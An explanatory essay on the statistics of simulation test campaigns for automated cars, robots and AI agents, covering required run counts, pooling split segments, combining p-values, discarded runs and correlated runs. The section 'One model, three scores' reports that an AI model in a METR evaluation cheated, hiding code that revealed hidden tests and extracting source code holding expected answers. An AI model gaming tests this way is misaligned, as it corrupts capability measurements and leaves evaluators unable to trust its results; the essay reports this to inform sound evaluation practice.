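# Statistical validity of safety claims when a simulation test campaign is split into separate runs

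## What a simulation campaign has to show, and how many runs it takes

Developers of automated cars, robots and AI agents test their systems in simulation because simulated failures hurt nobody and because a computer can run in a night situations that would take years to occur on a road or in a warehouse. The simulator sets up a situation (a pedestrian steps off the kerb, a robot arm meets a misplaced box, a software agent gets a request to clear out old customer records), the system responds, and a script scores the outcome. A large enough collection of such tests may support a numerical safety claim, for instance that the system fails in fewer than one scenario in a thousand, with 99% confidence. Large collections are expensive, and developers usually run them in batches, look at the results in between, and sometimes change the tests or repair the system before continuing. Whether the batches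 together still support the claim depends on what happened between them. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, since clinical trials also have interim results, and many of the methods for correcting a split test come from their work.

A driving planner is the software that decides when a car steers, brakes and accelerates. Suppose its developer has to show, at 99% confidence, that it fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000. A *run* is one simulated scenario (or, for a software agent, one episode of work) that ends either in failure, meaning the unsafe event occurred, or in no failure. A *segment* is a set of runs that execute together, after which someone may look at the results or change something. A *campaign* is all the segments whose results the developer combines to support one claim. The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that a run ends in failure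 when its scenario comes from the *operational distribution*, the frequencies with which scenarios occur in real use. The *required bound*, p0, is the value that p must stay below, here 0.001.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines almost the same quantity for automated vehicles, and leaves it to the assessor whether "failure" means a crash, a near miss or something else. When scenarios are drawn at random from the operational distribution, the paper treats the campaign as a series of Bernoulli trials, each independent of the others and with the same probability of failure, p. It also points out that covering every scenario type on a checklist does not measure p. Coverage records which parts of the scenario space the tests reached, but not how often real traffic reaches them.

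### Presuming the planner unacceptable

In the usual test, the developer assumes that the planner is unacceptable (p is 0.001 or more) and rejects that assumption only if an unacceptable planner would very rarely have produced results this good. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets up its test for driver-assistance systems this way. If the developer instead assumed the planner was safe and looked for evidence against it, ten clean runs would be enough to pass, and a planner would be more likely to pass the less it was tested.

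*False acceptance* (a type I error) is passing a system whose failure probability is at or above the required bound. *False rejection* is failing a system whose failure probability is below it. The developer sets an *error budget*, alpha, which is the largest probability of false acceptance allowed over the whole campaign. The planner's alpha is 1%, also stated as "99% confidence".

A planner that does not pass may still be a good one. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for AI agents, therefore uses three verdicts. An agent passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches the threshold, and fails if the upper end is below the threshold. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In one example, the threshold is 85%, the lower end is 78.9%, and the verdict is "inconclusive". The rule strictly limits the probability of a false pass to alpha only with the exact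 Clopper–Pearson interval, which the full proof uses, because the more common Wilson interval is an approximation.

The 99% is a property of the test procedure. If a hundred developers each tested a planner with p exactly 0.001, about one of them would pass. But a planner that has passed is not necessarily 99% likely to be acceptable. As an artificial example, suppose 1,000 planners take a test that requires 4,603 clean runs, and that 990 of them have p exactly 0.001 while the other ten have half that failure probability. About ten of the 990 unacceptable planners pass, and about one of the ten acceptable ones. Roughly nine in ten of the passing planners are therefore unacceptable, even though the test passes only 1% of unacceptable planners. Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe the frequentist reading in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*: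 the bound, rather than p, varies from one campaign to the next, and 99% of the bounds that one might compute lie above the true p. Giving a probability that this particular planner is acceptable also requires a prior opinion about planners.

Littlewood and Wright also complain that people who hear "99% confident that p is below 0.001" go on to treat p as if it were 0.001. I think this complaint is too often ignored in practice.

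They call that reading dangerously misleading because the remaining 1% of doubt leaves room for a far larger value. Even a true p of 0.001 does not guarantee a year of driving without failure, because such a planner has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 scenarios.

How a claim about single runs carries over to prolonged use depends on the task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must complete four steps to do something dangerous. Evaluators let it try each step ten times, and it never succeeds. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the first step, these forty results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support that claim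 for only 10 attempts.

### Counting the runs

The simplest test permits no failures at all. A planner with failure probability p gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Among unacceptable planners, the one most likely to slip through is the one exactly at the required bound, since any worse planner has a smaller chance of a clean record. So it is enough to make n large enough for that borderline case:

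(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ alpha, which gives n ≥ ln(alpha) / ln(1 − p0).

For the planner, ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = −4.60517 / −0.0010005 ≈ 4,602.87, so the developer needs 4,603 clean runs. When the bound p0 is small, 4.6 / p0 is close enough.

A single failure means the system fails this test, so a developer may prefer a longer test that allows a few failures. The calculation is the same, except that the binomial probabilities of one failure, two failures and so on, up to the number allowed, are added to the probability of none. Littlewood and Wright give totals of 4,603 runs with no failures and 6,636 with one. Their table for later failures, converted to the frequentist count, gives 8,403 with two. The pass rates below are calculated from the binomial distribution.

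| Failures allowed | Runs, fixed in advance | Pass rate if p = 0.001 | Pass rate if p = 0.0005 | Pass rate if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 | 6,636 | 1% | 16% | 86% |
| 2 | 8,403 | 1% | 21% | 95% |

The failure-free test needs the fewest runs, but it has a 90% chance of rejecting a planner that fails half as often as the bound permits. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system at about half the required bound and recommends choosing the number of tests by power analysis, which controls false rejection as well as false acceptance. Giving the planner a 90% chance of passing at p = 0.0005 takes roughly 40,000 runs with about 25 failures allowed, nearly nine times as many runs as the failure-free test.

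The same arithmetic applies to other machines. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating control policies learned by trial and error, uses it for a simulated walking robot with a looser target, a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence. Meeting that target takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail.

Each row of such a table stays within the error budget only if the developer chose it before seeing any results. A developer who plans 4,603 runs, sees one failure and continues to 6,636 gives a bad planner a second chance to pass, which raises the total probability of passing it. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions of a fixed test for this reason. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make the same point about agents, that an acceptance rule chosen after the results are in needs its own calibration.

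### From runs to distance

Road testers count miles or hours where simulation testers count runs. ISO 21448, the international standard on driving functions that can cause harm without any component breaking down, has a version of the formula for them. In the notation of Betschinske and colleagues, the distance to drive without a single hazardous event is

distance = −ln(alpha) / accepted rate.

This assumes that events follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a constant average rate. With an accepted rate of 0.001 per mile and an alpha of 1%, the formula gives 4,605.17 miles, almost the same as before.

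Raising the confidence level requires fairly little extra distance. In the forerunner of the standard, ISO (2019) notes that driving a distance of one divided by the rate yields 63% confidence. Raising that to 99% multiplies the distance by 4.6. (Betschinske and colleagues apply that factor to a starting point of 67%, for which the correct multiple is about 4.2.) Lowering the accepted rate adds much more distance, because the distance required is inversely proportional to the rate. Simon Burton of Bosch, writing in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), uses German crash statistics with 3.85 million km between collisions to calculate that 95% confidence requires 11.6 million collision-free test kilometres.

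Deaths are rarer still. The latest annual figure from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). At that rate, the formula requires about 419 million miles without a death for 99% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for RAND used 95% confidence and a rate of 1.09, which gave 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The same fleet would need about 19 years to drive 419 million miles. A simulator that takes two minutes per mile could cover that distance in about 19 months on a thousand machines. This is conceivable, but the result would apply to simulated roads rather than real ones.

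### Why campaigns come in pieces, and which pieces matter

The planner's 4,603 runs are modest by comparison, but developers seldom run even that many as a single block. At two minutes each, the runs would occupy one machine for more than six days, so the developer spreads them over many machines. The compute budget may come in monthly instalments. Many software teams produce a new build every night and test it before morning. When a run ends in a collision, testing may pause while somebody finds out whether the planner, the simulator or the scoring script was at fault.

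Splitting a campaign sometimes only divides the work. If the developer draws all 4,603 scenarios in advance, runs them on fifty machines and counts the failures after the last machine finishes, the claim is unchanged, because the number of failures has the same distribution on fifty machines as on one. The scenarios don't have to run in random order either. Littlewood and Wright describe tests of a nuclear reactor's shutdown software that ran in batches, one type of emergency at a time. The totals were still valid because the analysis depends only on the number of runs and the number of failures. The testers did have to finish every batch, since tests of burst pipes alone would not be a representative sample of everything that can go wrong in a reactor.

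Looking at results during testing does harm only when it opens another way to pass. In the failure-free test, the developer can inspect every run as it finishes and stop at the first failure, because stopping there can only lead to rejection. But Littlewood and Wright observe that an unrepaired system will eventually pass a test of 4,603 runs if its owner keeps repeating the test. For a planner exactly at the bound, the chance of at least one pass reaches 50% after 69 attempts. Most attempts end at the first failure, so all 69 take about 68,000 runs, which is well within reach of a simulator. *Optional stopping*, in which the results decide when testing ends and no rule accounts for it, is a milder form of the same problem.

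A developer may also change the test plan. Suppose the first 2,000 runs go badly at unlit junctions, and the team doubles the share of night scenarios to learn more. The scenarios no longer occur at their operational frequencies, so the raw proportion of failures overstates p. If the team had cut the night scenarios instead, the proportion would have fallen without any improvement in the planner. Reweighting can correct the frequencies if the team has recorded them. The team must handle the error budget separately, because the results of one segment have shaped the next. It can stay within that budget if the plan provided for such changes beforehand.

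A new build may have a different failure probability p, whereas looks at the results and changes of plan leave p the same and complicate only the statistical accounting. According to the 2019 ISO document, the average distance between unintended behaviours rises as developers remove faults and can drop again when they add a feature. Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons why a constant failure probability may not hold. Betschinske and colleagues require a new test after a modification, and Burton says that every change to the function or its environment means starting all over again. Without some further assumption about how one build relates to the next, 2,300 clean runs of Monday's planner and 2,303 of Tuesday's cannot be pooled as 4,603 clean runs of one planner. Tuesday's runs alone support the bound of 0.001 at about 90% confidence.

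## Pooling the segments, and deciding which runs count

A developer who runs one unchanged planner in three segments of about 1,535 runs, with no failure in any of them, can add the segments together and claim what a single block of 4,603 runs would support. The addition rests on five conditions:

- The planner, the simulator and the scoring script stay the same throughout.
- Every segment draws its scenarios from the same operational distribution.
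- The runs are independent of one another.
- The developer fixes the total number of runs, and the number of failures allowed, before the first segment starts.
- The developer reports every segment.

The boundaries between segments can fall anywhere, and the segments can differ in length.

The first three conditions come straight from the algebra. Zhao and colleagues give the likelihood of k failures in a sequence of n random scenarios as

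pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

If the segments are independent, the joint likelihood of their results is the product of one such term per segment. If p is also the same in each, the exponents add up, and the product is the same expression with the total failures and total runs in place of k and n, exactly as for one undivided block. The last two conditions do not appear in the formula, but they matter because the error budget covers everything the developer would have done had the results been different, such as stopping early or leaving out a bad segment.

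Under these conditions the two totals carry all the information about p. If two failures occur in 4,603 runs, every placement of the two among the runs is equally likely, whatever p is, so their positions don't help to estimate it. Statisticians call such a total a *sufficient statistic*. *An examination of the generalised pooled binomial distribution and its information properties* (2021) gives a similar result for tests on pooled samples, where counts from pools of the same size can be added without losing information. The same rule applies in physics when events are counted against a background. According to *The uniformly most powerful test of statistical significance for counting-type experiments*, an experiment in several runs should use the counts summed over all of them, though modifying the apparatus between runs makes it a separate case.

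The test results are weak evidence of whether the conditions held. A planner with p = 0.001 has a 22% chance of completing a segment of 1,535 runs without a failure, and one with p = 0.0005 has a 46% chance. A planner that got worse halfway through the campaign could therefore plausibly produce three segments without a failure. To check the conditions, the developer needs records of the build number, the simulator version and the scenario generator's settings. For a software agent, the developer also needs to record the version of the underlying language model, which its provider may update without telling anyone.

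### Why combining p-values loses so much

Sometimes the person combining the segments has only a p-value from each. The *p-value* is the probability that a planner exactly at the required bound would do at least as well as the tested planner did. For one clean segment of 1,535 runs, it is 0.999¹⁵³⁵, or about 0.215, so a single segment supports the bound of 0.001 at only 78% confidence. For the pooled counts, the p-value is about 0.01.

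The best-known way of combining p-values is Fisher's method. It adds the natural logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per p-value. For the three clean segments, the statistic is 9.21 with six degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is about 0.16. Fisher's method therefore supports the claim at 84% confidence, using the same 4,605 clean runs that just meet the 99% target when pooled.

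The chi-square distribution assumes that each p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, three p-values can have a product of 0.01 or less in many ways, such as 0.02, 0.6 and 0.8, with a total probability of 0.16. But the lowest p-value a segment of 1,535 runs can produce is 0.215, for no failures, followed by 0.55 for one failure and 0.80 for two. The product can therefore be as low as 0.01 only if all three segments have no failures. For a borderline planner, the probability of that is 0.01, and the rest of the 0.16 comes from combinations of p-values that these segments cannot produce.

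The loss grows with the number of segments. If the developer splits the same clean runs into five segments, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.51. With ten segments it gives 0.98, so a campaign with no failures appears to provide no evidence of safety. With three segments, the developer would need 2,801 clean runs in each to reach 0.01, or 8,403 in total, the same number a pooled test needs if it allows two failures.

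*Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (Rubin-Delanchy, Heard and Lawson, 2015) describes Fisher's method as exact for continuous p-values and conservative for any others. *Testing with p*-values* (2020) adds that a p-value from a discrete statistic averages more than one half when the presumption under test is true. For the borderline planner's segments, the average is 0.62. This conservatism can have severe consequences. Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues applied several combination methods to connection records from about 18,000 computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had staged an attack. Fisher's method with ordinary p-values ranked the most active of the attacking computers joint 8,118th for suspicious behaviour.

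A partial repair replaces each p-value with a *mid-p-value*, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the Los Alamos data, this moved the attacking computer up to second place. It helps the planner less. Each clean segment has a mid-p-value of 0.108, and the ordinary chi-square table then gives a combined value of 0.037, but Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues prove that using this table is safe only when the number of segments is large. Of their bounds that hold for three segments, the best one for Fisher's statistic gives 0.16 again. A bound on the average of the mid-p-values gives about 0.025, which is still weaker evidence than the 0.01 from the pooled counts.

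A more thorough repair comes from Contador and Wu (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values*. They adjust the statistic for its coarseness and compare it with a distribution that has the same, smaller spread. One of their simulations resembles a test campaign, with a hundred batches of five trials each and a test of whether the event rate is below 10%. Fisher's statistic fits its reference distribution badly there because batches with no events are so common, while Pearson's related statistic fits well. With the adjustment, Pearson's statistic detects a rate below 10% almost as often as the most powerful possible test, which uses the total count over all 500 trials. A developer who has the counts therefore gains nothing by combining p-values instead. Methods of Fisher's type are useful when a plan changes between segments and the raw counts should no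 longer be pooled.

Multiplying the p-values looks tempting, because 0.215 × 0.215 × 0.215 is 0.01, the right answer. This works only for a campaign without failures. If one segment has a single failure, the product is 0.025, while the pooled counts give 0.056. The product overstates the evidence by more than a factor of two. (E-values, a different measure of evidence, can be multiplied.)

### Averages of rates and of bounds

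Averaging the segments' failure rates is the wrong way to get an overall rate when the segments differ in length. Suppose a campaign has 8 failures in a first segment of 4,000 runs, followed by two segments of 300 runs each with no failures. The three rates are 0.2%, 0% and 0%, and their average is 0.07%, which is below the required 0.1%. But the campaign as a whole had 8 failures in 4,600 runs, or 0.17%. The average is too low because it gives each short segment as much weight as the long one. When the segments are equal in length, the average is the correct overall rate, but it doesn't show how many runs it is based on, so a rate of zero after 30 runs looks the same as a rate of zero after 4,603.

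Averaging confidence bounds has the opposite defect. A clean segment of 1,535 runs has a 99% upper bound of about 0.003. The average of any number of such bounds is also about 0.003, so adding segments never brings it closer to 0.001, even though pooling three segments would reach that bound. Choosing the lowest of several bounds is worse, because it gives a bad planner several chances to pass, just as repeating a failed test does.

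### Runs that drop out

All of this takes the counts as given, but someone has to decide which runs to include, because some end with neither a failure nor a success. The simulator may crash, the run may exceed its time limit, or a reviewer may mark an episode as invalid because the task was broken.

Let d be the share of runs that the developer discards. The failure probability over all scenarios is then

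p = (1 − d) × (failure probability among kept runs) + d × (failure probability among discarded runs).

The campaign measures the failure probability of only the kept runs. If d is 1% and nobody knows why the discarded runs dropped out, their failure probability could be as high as 1. Even if the kept runs fail only once in ten thousand, p could then be 1.01%, ten times the required bound. More clean runs do not help, because they do not change d. A developer who keeps 4,603 clean runs and discards 46 others has, in the worst case, 46 failures in 4,649 runs, which gives a 99% upper confidence bound on p of about 1.4%.

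Although the worst case is extreme, discarded runs can be more dangerous than the rest for ordinary reasons. A physics engine may become unstable at the moment two vehicles touch. Crowded scenes take longer to compute, so they reach the time limit more often. An agent stuck in a loop may do damage on each pass until the time limit ends the run.

A common practice is to replace every invalid run with a new one. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way passed through. In about half the runs they corrupted the car's perception, for example by hiding a vehicle or adding one that did not exist. When the simulator crashed or stopped with an error, they discarded the log and repeated the condition until it had the planned number of valid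 runs. If the car waited forever for a gap, they counted the run as valid and collision-free.

The final dataset has 18,356 runs, and the corrupted perception roughly tripled the odds of a collision. Nascimento and colleagues put the number of runs before the discards at around 10,000 with corruption and 9,000 without. These figures imply a loss of about 3% in each group, though the rounding makes this a rough guess. Similar losses in both groups are mildly reassuring for a comparison between them, which was the purpose of the study, but they would invalidate a claim about the collision probability itself. Just over 1% of the kept runs without corruption ended in a collision, and if all the discarded ones had too, the true figure would be above 4%. Repeating runs until the quota is full also makes the loss harder to notice, because the dataset has the planned size however many runs the developer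 discarded.

Whole segments can drop out as well. A borderline planner has a 0.215 chance of completing a segment of 1,535 runs without a failure. If the developer runs five segments and may report any three, the chance of having three clean ones to report is 7%, compared with 1% if it runs only three. If the developer instead continues until three segments are clean, it will need about 14 on average, and the planner is certain to pass. This can happen without dishonesty, because developers tend to examine a segment more closely when it contains a failure. They then tend to find a reason to exclude it, such as a wrong setting or an outdated map, even though the clean segments may have had the same problem.

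### One model, three scores

With AI agents, even a run that finishes normally may be hard to classify. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that the model completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it concealed code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

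METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. If those runs count as successes, the estimate rises above 270 hours. If METR discards them, it is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. The 11.3-hour estimate puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 71-hour estimate is far above the at least 16 hours that METR had published for Claude Mythos Preview. METR regards none of the three estimates as a robust measurement.

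Discarding the runs in which the model cheated produced the widest interval here. The cheating was spread unevenly over the tasks, so discarding those runs left several informative long tasks with no data. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer. METR believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats. The share of discarded runs therefore depends partly on the test set-up, and two laboratories using the same model and the same exclusion rule could keep different sets of runs.

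The most cautious score depends on the claim. A company that wants an agent to do honest work should count cheating as failure. But if the claim is that a model cannot yet carry out long and dangerous projects, it is more cautious to assume that a model that cheated could also have done the task properly, which leads to a higher score. METR's standard rule gives the lowest of the three scores. METR did conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

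### Keeping every run in the count

Simulation campaigns lose runs in the same way that clinical trials lose patients. Patients often drop out because the treatment is not helping or makes them ill, so an analysis of only those who remain makes the drug look better than it is. Under the *intention-to-treat* principle, statisticians analyse every patient in the group to which chance assigned them, whatever happened afterwards. A simulation campaign can do the same by recording every scenario when the generator draws it, before the run starts, and keeping it in the total however the run ends. This keeps every run and segment in the count, but the developer still needs a rule for missing outcomes.

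The simplest rule is to count every run without an outcome as a failure. This requires no assumption about why the run stopped, but the developer has to allow for such runs in advance, like any other failures, and allowing for just one adds about 2,000 runs to the campaign. Under this rule, a campaign cannot realistically support a bound of 0.001 unless fewer than one run in a thousand has no outcome, so repairing the simulator first may take less work.

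If a power cut unrelated to what the planner was doing stops forty machines, the developer can exclude the lost runs and replace them, because the surviving runs fail with the same probability as the lost ones would have. The plan has to list such causes in advance, and whoever applies the list should work from the machine logs without seeing whether the planner was in trouble. Even a power cut can introduce some bias, because it is more likely to interrupt long runs, which may be the difficult ones. A time-out seldom belongs on the list, because the planner or the agent may have caused it.

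If the random seeds were archived, the developer can rerun a crashed scenario, which is better than replacing it with a new draw that would probably be easier. A seed is the number from which the simulator generates its random choices. With the seed, the build and the simulator version, the developer can recreate the scenario, run it on the repaired simulator and record the outcome. Any other runs that the repair could affect need repeating too. Some simulators, and most hosted language models, do not behave identically from the same seed, so a rerun may turn out differently from the run it replaces. The plan should therefore allow only one rerun per lost run and accept its outcome. If the scenario crashes the simulator again, it stays in the total as a failure.

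## Whether the runs are independent, in driving and in agent simulation

Even a complete count of runs overstates the evidence if the runs depend on one another. Two runs are *independent* if, once p is known, learning that one failed does not change the probability that the other fails. Runs are *identically distributed* if they have the same failure probability. The formula for the probability of a clean campaign, (1 − p)ⁿ, requires both properties because it multiplies n identical factors.

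Runs stop being independent when a single random draw affects several of them. A fault in the planner's code is present in every run, but it doesn't violate independence because its effect is already part of p. Runs of nearly identical scenarios are also independent if the developer drew each scenario afresh from the operational distribution.

Such a draw is a *shared cause*, something that a group of runs has in common but that would vary in real use. For example, the developer may generate dozens of variants from one recorded junction. Runs may also be linked through *memory*, when one run leaves behind something that affects later ones, such as an uncleared simulator cache. *Drift* is a change in the failure probability during the campaign, for instance because a provider has updated its hosted language model.

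*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects examples of all of these from earlier work on software. Inputs that cause failure tend to lie close together, so a system that enters such a region keeps failing until it leaves. A first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next one more likely. Conditions can also get steadily harder, as they do for an aircraft flying into bad weather.

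If the failure probability drifts during a campaign but the runs are independent, a clean record of 4,603 runs still supports a bound on the average probability, because the chance of a clean campaign is never higher than it would be if every run had that average. Suppose, however, that a hosted model's failure probability is 0.0001 in the first half of the campaign and 0.0015 in the second. The average, 0.0008, meets the required bound, but the later model, which customers will get, does not.

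### A hundred scenarios, forty-six variants each

Shared causes are harder to deal with. Suppose the developer has 100 recorded traffic situations, makes 46 variants of each by changing the weather, the paint on the cars and the exact speeds, and gets 4,600 clean runs. If the runs are independent, they support the bound of 0.001 at almost exactly 99% confidence.

Suppose that none of those changes matters to the planner, so that the 46 variants of a base scenario either all pass or all fail. The campaign then contains only 100 independent trials. The confidence in the 0.001 bound is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and the 99% upper bound on p is about 4.5%. A planner exactly at the required bound would pass this test nine times in ten, although the error budget is one in a hundred.

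Real campaigns fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians measure where a campaign falls with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same group, or cluster. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) treats each AI agent task as a cluster of several runs and equivalently defines ρ as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks rather than from the agent's inconsistency on the same task.

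For clusters of m runs each, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With 46 variants per base scenario, the 4,600 runs have an effective sample size of about 3,170 if ρ is 0.01 and about 840 if ρ is 0.1.

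Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulate 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate is 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure is 7.3. More attempts per task reduce only the part of the error that comes from the agent's inconsistency. The rest comes from testing only 20 tasks, and it would remain however many times the developer attempted each one.

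A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually add new base scenarios before new variants. The exception is when the claim covers only the tasks on the list, because more attempts at those tasks can make the estimate of the average as precise as needed.

Clustering doesn't always change the result much. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) measures how much agents gain from *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions, in 947 cases clustered by skill, agent software and repeated trial. When the study resampled whole skills instead of single cases, the interval for the average gain was 0.190 to 0.235, similar to the one that ignored the clusters. This check doesn't help with a campaign that had no failures, because every resample would also have none.

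If one cause affects every run, the whole campaign is a single cluster, and its effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives this limit in a study of people's votes between chatbot answers. It shows that the number of votes to collect grows without bound as the required number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, though the correlation in the votes it analysed was negligible. A correlation of just 0.00022 between all runs would put the planner's target of 4,603 independent runs out of reach. A simulator that generates every pedestrian from one flawed model of walking could plausibly cause that much correlation.

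### Why the correction fails when nothing fails

The design effect corrects a variance, but the planner's test depends on the probability of seeing no failures, and a correction that is right for the variance can be badly wrong for that probability. The table shows how often a borderline planner, with p = 0.001, would produce 4,600 clean runs on 100 base scenarios with 46 variants each. The figures are calculated, and the values of ρ are rounded.

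| Where the borderline planner fails | ρ | Chance of 4,600 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often in every base scenario | 0 | 1% |
| In every variant of 1 base scenario in 10,000, and in 0.09% of runs elsewhere | 0.1 | 1.6% |
| At rates that vary between base scenarios along a beta curve | 0.1 | 19% |
| In a tenth of the variants of 1 base scenario in 100, and nowhere else | 0.1 | 37% |
| In every variant of 1 base scenario in 1,000, and nowhere else | 1 | 90% |

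The three middle rows have the same p and ρ, but their chance of false acceptance ranges from 1.6% to 37%. The usual formula, with the effective sample size of about 840, gives 43%, which is too high for all three.

Kaur (2026) warns against that substitution in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper covers attempts to provoke harmful answers from language models, where many prompts come from the same few templates. Kaur treats the effective sample size as only a rough guide and recommends reporting a *beta-binomial* bound beside the ordinary one. In the beta-binomial model, each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, as in the table's third row. I think reporting both bounds is a reasonable default, but the fourth row shows that a beta-binomial calculation can still be too optimistic.

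Either method needs a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a campaign with no failures because the results are equally compatible with a ρ of 0 and a ρ of 1. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a security study of AI agents, recorded no events in 141 trials. Counting trials gives a 95% interval with an upper end of 2.7%. But the trials came from only nine configurations, and counting those instead raises the upper end to 30%. The configurations also varied in size, with up to 30 trials each, so the cluster size to use in the design effect was 26 rather than the average of about 16.

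An estimate of ρ from an event more common than a collision, such as hard braking, may not hold for collisions, because correlation depends on the threshold that defines the event. In an experiment from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 clustered rows of document data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for a question about the median and about 621 for one about the 95th percentile, so the rarer event was less correlated. Collisions could instead be more correlated than hard braking if most of them come from a few badly handled junctions. Unless a developer has good evidence about how failures cluster, the defensible count of independent observations is the number of base scenarios.

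### How a clean record can lower confidence

Salako and Zhao instead build doubt about independence into the analysis. They use a model that Jerome Klotz published in 1973, with two unknowns, the failure probability p and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous run failed. The runs are independent when λ equals p, and failures come in bursts when λ is larger.

When failures come in bursts, a planner is more likely to get through a campaign without any, because the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer parts of it. Suppose half of the borderline planner's failures are followed by another in the next run. Its chance of completing 4,603 runs without a failure is then 10% instead of 1%, and the developer needs about twice as many clean runs to bring that chance back down to 1%.

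Nobody knows λ in advance. Salako and Zhao therefore ask what an assessor can justify before testing starts, which may be no more than a few rough probabilities, and then find the most pessimistic set of beliefs that is consistent with them. The result is the lowest confidence that the assessor could reasonably hold. ("Confidence" here is the assessor's own probability that p meets the bound, and no longer a property of the test procedure.)

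In their first example, scaled to the planner, an assessor is 75% sure before testing that p is at most 0.0001. Suppose the assessor also puts a 1% probability on the runs being positively correlated. By their formula, confidence that p is below 0.001 rises to a peak of about 97.5% after some 5,300 clean runs. It then declines, and is down to 34% after 50,000.

The fall occurs because a clean record has two possible explanations. In the favourable one, the planner fails once in 10,000 runs, which is the lowest rate the pessimistic analysis allows. Even at that rate, the chance of 50,000 clean runs is less than 1%. In the unfavourable one, p is just above the required bound and the runs are perfectly correlated, so either all of them fail or none does. The chance of a clean campaign is then 99.9%, however long the campaign is. Each additional clean run therefore makes the favourable explanation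 less likely relative to the unfavourable one.

An assessor who has seen a few failures can end up more confident in a safety claim than one who has seen none. One failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation, because perfectly correlated runs would all have ended the same way. If a long series of successes follows, a low p becomes the best remaining explanation, and the assessor's confidence can eventually approach certainty. This takes a great many runs, and even more if the failures were consecutive. It does not work for an assessor who strongly suspected positive correlation from the start.

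The effect also disappears if the prior allows some probability that the system has no faults. A faultless system never fails a run, so more clean runs don't make the favourable explanation less likely. In the planner's example, if 75% is instead the prior probability that the system is faultless, confidence rises towards 98.7% and doesn't fall back. Salako and Zhao think such a prior is reasonable for the simple protection software of a nuclear reactor, but not for a car that depends on machine learning.

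I think this worst-case argument matters in practice, because a scoring script that never reports a failure, or a scenario generator that never produces a hard case, would make the runs perfectly correlated. More clean runs cannot expose either fault, but running a deliberately defective build through the same campaign can, because that build should fail. Kaur asks for the same check, called a positive control, in tests of language models, and finds that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report their scores.

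The importance of the independence assumption varies widely. Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 clean tests of a system that cannot be faultless. Under independence, the 99% bound is 0.000047. A 0.35% suspicion of positive correlation raises it to 0.1, about two thousand times as high. With a weaker suspicion, or a system that may be faultless, the bound can stay close to the independent one. They also find cases in which a firm belief in independence is more cautious early in testing but becomes less cautious as clean runs accumulate.

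Assuming that runs are independent can be cautious, most simply when they are negatively correlated. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of scenario, and the planner always fails one and never fails the rest. A campaign of 4,603 randomly drawn runs has about a 1% chance of missing the bad type. A developer who instead runs every type at least four times is certain to find it. Those runs are negatively correlated, because running one type makes the remaining runs more likely to be of other types, and the formula that assumes independence understates the evidence.

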